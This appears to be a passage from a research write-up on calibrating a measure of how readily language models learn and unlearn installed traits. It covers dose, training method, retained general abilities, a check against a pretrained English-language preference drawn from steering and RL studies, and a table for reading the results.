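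Hahm and colleagues also tested the reverse direction on Qwen. For two characters, training on the other behavior of each pair brought out its partner in 100% and 97% of answers. Training on Ducky's rubber-duck voice made the model discourage friendships, but training it to discourage friendships never brought out the voice. They suggest, but did not test, that the training answers may have taught the model not to talk like a duck, because those answers discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice.

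The study used only one dose of documents and measured how often a behavior appeared after a fixed amount of training, so it does not calibrate learning speed. A follow-up could easily vary the number of documents and count the examples each model needs, but it would have to keep the learning rate the same across doses. Hahm and colleagues raised the rate tenfold for gpt-oss-20B and Ducky because the usual rate did not teach the rubber-duck voice well enough.

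Calibration also needs more than one way of installing a trait. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, with seven training methods. They adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference version. Tools that read a model's activations still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they tested this on.

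Learning speed could depend on the training method in the same way. The calibration has failed if changing the method shifts the adjusted ratio more than doubling the dose does, even if the ratio ranks the doses correctly within each method. Szablewski and colleagues did not vary a quirk's strength, but they name doing so as a useful next step.

Installing the trait must also leave the model's general abilities intact, because a damaged model may learn slowly in both directions for reasons unrelated to the trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) requires that a model with an installed trait keep these abilities and reliably show the behavior, and finds that earlier studies mostly reported only how often the behavior appeared.

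Dose is only one possible measure of how deeply a trait is embedded. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests an installed belief by asking the model about it directly, checking whether it affects related tasks, and challenging it with hostile instructions, self-criticism and debate. An experimenter could give similar tests to the formal and casual models. If the adjusted ratio tracked the dose but not how well the trait withstood challenges, it would measure past training but be a poor guide to resistance.

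### A check against a known prior

Installed traits come from short training runs, so a fair test should also apply the measure to a preference that a model acquired in pretraining. A preference for English is a convenient choice because many models were trained on far more English than any other language.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found directions in models' activations that separate two languages, then added them at many layers and strengths while the models generated text. The table gives the share of outputs that switched to the intended language without becoming repetitive.

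| Model and other language | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Chinese | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Chinese | 0.147 | 0.462 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Chinese | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Chinese | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Chinese | 0.111 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Spanish | 0.232 | 0.447 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Spanish | 0.202 | 0.359 |

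Steering toward English worked over a wider range of settings in all eight cases. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish. A preference for English would produce this pattern, and the Chinese–Spanish pair acts as a partial control.

However, Srivastav kept the weights frozen, so these results are about steering, not training. The size of the asymmetry is also hard to interpret. The ratio between the two columns ranges from 1.7 for Gemma to 12.5 for Qwen 3.5 9B, and some of the larger Qwen models drifted toward English even when Srivastav pushed their activations in random directions.

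*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides some evidence. It trained several models on translated math problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. OLMo 2 1B had been pretrained mostly on English text, and when it was trained on Chinese problems, the share of Chinese words in its reasoning fell from 75.8% to 0.3%. The share for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a more multilingual model, stayed at about 93%. But OLMo's accuracy also rose by 34 percentage points. The models reason better in English, so switching to English earned more reward, and the switch could reflect ability as well as preference.

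A cleaner test would use supervised fine-tuning on the same answers in English, Chinese and Spanish. Training the model to switch from English to another language should take more examples than training it to switch back, and this asymmetry should be smaller in a model with more balanced pretraining data. Switching between Chinese and Spanish should show little asymmetry if the pretraining data contained similar amounts of both. The experimenter would have to match the translations by content rather than token count, because the same answer can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages.

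### Reading the results

Every row assumes that the experimenter fixed the thresholds in advance. All but the last two rows also assume that the measure passed calibration and that the result held across seeds and learning rates.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The raw ratio is 4 in both M and the control, so the adjusted ratio is 1 | The data or the behaviors cause the asymmetry. The test gives no evidence that M favors A. |
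| The adjusted ratio is well above 1 in both the common-start and crossed designs | M favors A more strongly than the control does. |
| The adjusted ratio is above 1 only from the common start | M has a head start toward A, but 200 examples are enough to hide it. |
| The adjusted ratio is above 1 only in the crossed design | The first leg changed how the copies learn. Relearning an old habit is one possible cause. |
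| The formal and casual copies both drift toward A during neutral training | Part of the quick return to A happens without any training toward A. |
| M needs many more examples than the control in both directions, and the adjusted ratio is 1 | M is harder to train in general. The result does not favor A or B. |
| The adjusted ratio moves from above 1 to below 1 when the learning rate or threshold changes | The training procedure determines the result, so it supports no claim about M. |
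| The adjusted ratio fails to rank the installed traits by dose | The measure does not work for this pair, whatever ratio M gives. |
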